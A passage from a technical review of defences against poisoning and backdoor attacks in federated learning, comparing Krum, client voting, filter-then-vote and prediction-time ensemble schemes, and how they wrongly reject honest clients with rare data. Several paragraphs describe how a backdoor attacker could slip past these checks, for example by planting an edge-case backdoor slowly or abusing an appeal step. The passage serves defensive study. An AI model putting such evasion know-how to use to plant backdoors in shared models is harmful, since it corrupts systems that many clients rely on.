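This is better than the calculation above suggests, probably because voters could identify the malicious clients without the rare images, by their slower progress on the main task, as with other backdoors. An attacker that trained for longer, or planted the backdoor more slowly, might avoid this side effect. The test also didn't combine the edge-case attack with false votes.

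Two studies cover voting but not this attack. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) used a 3×3-pixel patch as the trigger. Mazetto and Zarpelão (2026), in *A Triad of Defenses to Mitigate Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested only attacks that damage general accuracy.

A test on rare inputs also has to control which examples the voters hold. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), which evaluates defences for systems that detect network intrusions, notes that studies often use trusted data that overlap with the clients' data, or filters that are given the attacker's trigger in advance. A voting scheme would get a similar advantage if the experimenter gave the voters some of the Southwest plane images. A fair test would report how many voters have such examples and vary that number.

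### Honest clients that look like attackers

Wang and colleagues also showed how a defence can harm honest clients with rare data. They divided the Southwest photos between the attacker and ten honest clients, then counted whose updates the server accepted. Krum never selected an update from any of these 11 clients. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted one from one of the honest clients, but only when several of them trained in the same round, presumably because their updates were then close enough together to be accepted.

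In another experiment, 90 clients had evenly distributed data, and one honest client also had 588 correctly labelled photos of planes from WOW, another airline. Krum rejected both the attacker and this client, and the final model was poor at recognising WOW planes. Without a defence, the model learned to recognise them, but it also learned the backdoor.

Counting votes between updates has the same weakness when honest updates are scattered, since an unusual client has few near neighbours. Client voting can also reject honest updates. With 40% of clients malicious and flipping labels, FLShield kept 91% of honest updates in the cluster version and 87% in the version with one mixture per client. Kabir and colleagues note that it also filters out honest updates that don't generalise well, and that this sometimes made the model more accurate than a perfect filter did. But an update from a client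 with rare data is just the kind that may do poorly on everyone else's examples. Average accuracy can rise while the model gets worse for that client. (BaFFLe's false rejections are different, because they discard everyone's work for the round.)

Defences differ a lot in how many honest clients they reject. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha and colleagues, 2026) reports that its scheme, which doesn't use client votes, wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of honest clients on uneven data, while the nearest baseline of similar effectiveness flagged 31% to 32%. At those rates, in the running example, FedSurrogate would reject fewer than eight of the 80 honest updates and the baseline about 25.

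### A second chance for rejected updates

A vote can also rescue updates that a similarity test has rejected. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing harm to the rare in combating the malicious*, built a scheme for this with a filter followed by a vote:

1. The server adds up each client's squared distances to all the others and keeps the five clients with the lowest totals. It averages their models right away, so training doesn't have to wait for the vote.
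2. All clients test the rejected models on their own data. A voter approves a model if it is at least as accurate as the shared model.
3. The server adds every model that more than half of the voters approve to a later average. A separate program, trained by reinforcement learning, sets its weight according to how much it should improve accuracy.

The tests had ten clients, two of them malicious. Only one client, an honest one, trained on a certain class, the digit 0 in one dataset and airplanes in CIFAR-10. Training ran for 500 rounds, and voting began at round 100. The table shows how often the server admitted the client with the rare class and the malicious clients on the digit dataset, using the version of the scheme with a pre-trained weighting program.

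| Attack | Rare-data client, Multi-Krum | Malicious clients, Multi-Krum | Rare-data client, filter and vote | Malicious clients, filter and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 0% | 0% | 98.9% | 0% |
| A Little Is Enough | 0% | 21.5% | 76.0% | 8.5% |
| Min-Max | 0% | 17.0% | 73.5% | 10.3% |
| Fang | 0% | 34.7% | 64.0% | 14.6% |

The vote clearly helps keep the rare-data client's honest updates from being lost. With flipped labels, accuracy over all classes was about 7% higher than with Multi-Krum on the digits and 8% higher on CIFAR-10. Most of this gain probably comes from the rare class, which makes up about a tenth of the test images and which Multi-Krum's model couldn't recognise at all. It is less clear why fewer malicious models were accepted, because the filter works much like Multi-Krum and the vote can only add models to those the filter has accepted.

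The test's main problem is that the voters had examples of the rare class. Jiang and colleagues added random samples from a small outside dataset covering all the classes to every client's test data. They argue that this is realistic in fault diagnosis, where a company may have examples of a fault for testing but not for training. Without those samples, nine of the ten voters would have judged the rare-data client's model only on classes it had no special knowledge of, and they might well have rejected it. If a trusted dataset with every class exists, the server could run the tests itself, as it does in Bant.

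The malicious voters were also weak, since they voted at random instead of supporting each other. The tests didn't include backdoors either, and a second chance could let those through. A filter might reject an update with an edge-case backdoor because it is unusual, and the voters might then approve it because it doesn't lower accuracy on their own data. If the update also improved accuracy on ordinary inputs, the weighting program could give it a high weight.

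### Voting at prediction time

A group of clients can also train several models and let them vote on each prediction. If only a few of the models have a backdoor, the others outvote them, however rare the input is, so nobody has to notice the backdoor before the models are used.

Mazetto and Zarpelão combine this with local testing. The server assigns clients to groups at random, and a client can belong to more than one. It averages the updates within each group and sends all the group models to every client. Each client measures the models' F1 scores on its own data and continues training from the best one. After training, the group models vote on the answer for each new input.

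They tested the scheme on handwritten digits with up to 50 clients, and on phone-sensor data from 30 people doing everyday activities such as walking and sitting. On the digits, the F1 score stayed above 0.8 with 90% of clients malicious, both when the attackers relabelled every digit as 0 and when they set all parameters to zero. Krum, the trimmed mean and the median kept the score above 0.8 only when at most 20% of clients were malicious.

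The result with 90% of clients malicious is hard to explain. With 50 clients and about three per group, about 73% of groups would have no honest member. A majority of models could give the right answer only if many of these groups still produced working models, so the attacks may have been weaker than they sound. When malicious clients also picked the worst model to continue from, performance held until about half of the clients were malicious.

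The vote at prediction time can override what models learn from honest clients with rare data. With 50 clients and 15 groups of about three, each client belongs to 0.9 groups on average. If only one client has the data to train a model to recognise some rare input, about one model in 15 learns it, and the other 14 can outvote that model. Mazetto and Zarpelão acknowledge that their scheme can't distinguish poor data from malice and may exclude useful contributions.

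Choosing the best model in every round also weakens protection against rare backdoors. A backdoored group model can do well on ordinary data, so honest clients may choose it, train from it and carry the backdoor into their own groups.

CARVY-FL avoids this by training a separate model for each group. Nakada and colleagues put each client in exactly one group, so one malicious client can corrupt at most one model. If that client changes its model's vote from the right answer to a wrong one, the right answer's lead shrinks by at most two. Suppose 15 of 20 models give the right answer and five give the same wrong one. Four malicious clients can't change the result, but five can force a tie. The guarantee holds for any attack, including a backdoor on an input that no client has tested.

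Each group also needs varied data, because a model trained without any 7s can't vote for 7. In the tests, each of 100 clients had images of only two of the ten digits. The server clustered the clients by their updates after one pass through their data, then built each group from clients in different clusters. With 50 training images per client, these groups guaranteed over 80% accuracy against five malicious clients, compared with two malicious clients for random groups.

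The guarantee holds only when there are few attackers. In the running example, 20 attackers spread over 20 groups of five would corrupt every model. Guaranteeing a clean majority would require groups of at most two clients, so each model would learn from very little data. When 10 or 11 clients were malicious, the backdoor sometimes worked better against the varied groups than against random ones, because random assignment had put some attackers in the same group.

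### Remedies and what they cost

**Panels with varied data** make it more likely that some voter has a relevant example. To choose such a panel, the server has to find out what data clients hold, which somewhat reduces their privacy. It can ask the clients, who may lie to get onto the panel, or infer it from their updates, as CARVY-FL does for its groups. An attacker can also shape its update to influence what the server infers. Inference worked in every trial on handwritten digits, but failed in one of ten trials on Fashion-MNIST at two of the four data sizes. The clients in these trials had entirely different classes, whereas a few unusual planes among thousands of ordinary photos would change an update much less, so the server would probably not notice them.

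Voting on each class separately stops common classes from hiding damage to a rare one. It also makes voters with different data easier to compare. When half of each client's data came from a single class, the reports of FLShield's voters differed on average by 0.0126 if they had the same main class and by 0.0128 if they didn't. But if only three of ten voters have enough examples of a class, two liars among them could control its score. Class votes also do little to protect rare inputs within a common class. For example, images of Southwest planes belong to the plane class, so a voter with many ordinary planes may see almost no change in the class average when only the Southwest images are affected.

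With **reduced weight**, the server still counts a suspicious update, but for less. If the server halves the weight, an honest client with rare data needs about twice as many rounds to teach the model the same thing, and an attacker needs about twice as many to plant a backdoor. Combined with a norm limit, this gives other checks more time, but it doesn't help the server tell the two clients apart.

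FedSurrogate replaces a rejected update with a scaled-down one from a similar, trusted client. This limits the damage from a wrong rejection if another client has similar data. If no other client has the rare examples, the model still doesn't learn from them.

**Appeals** would let the server act on a single voter's evidence without giving that voter a veto. One rejection could start a review, and the server would discard the model only if the review confirmed the problem. In the earlier example, the server would have an 86% chance of reviewing the backdoored model. Malicious clients could also force it to review 90% of clean models, so each review has to take little work, or the server has to limit how many reviews a client can request.

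A reviewer also needs the rare examples and a reliable way to check their labels. DTrust does this for web traffic with public malware scanners. An honest client whose update was rejected could similarly appeal by sending a few examples that show what its update improves. An attacker could also appeal, by sending photos of Southwest planes labelled as trucks. Anyone can see that those labels are wrong, but checking the label on a scan of a rare disease might require a specialist.
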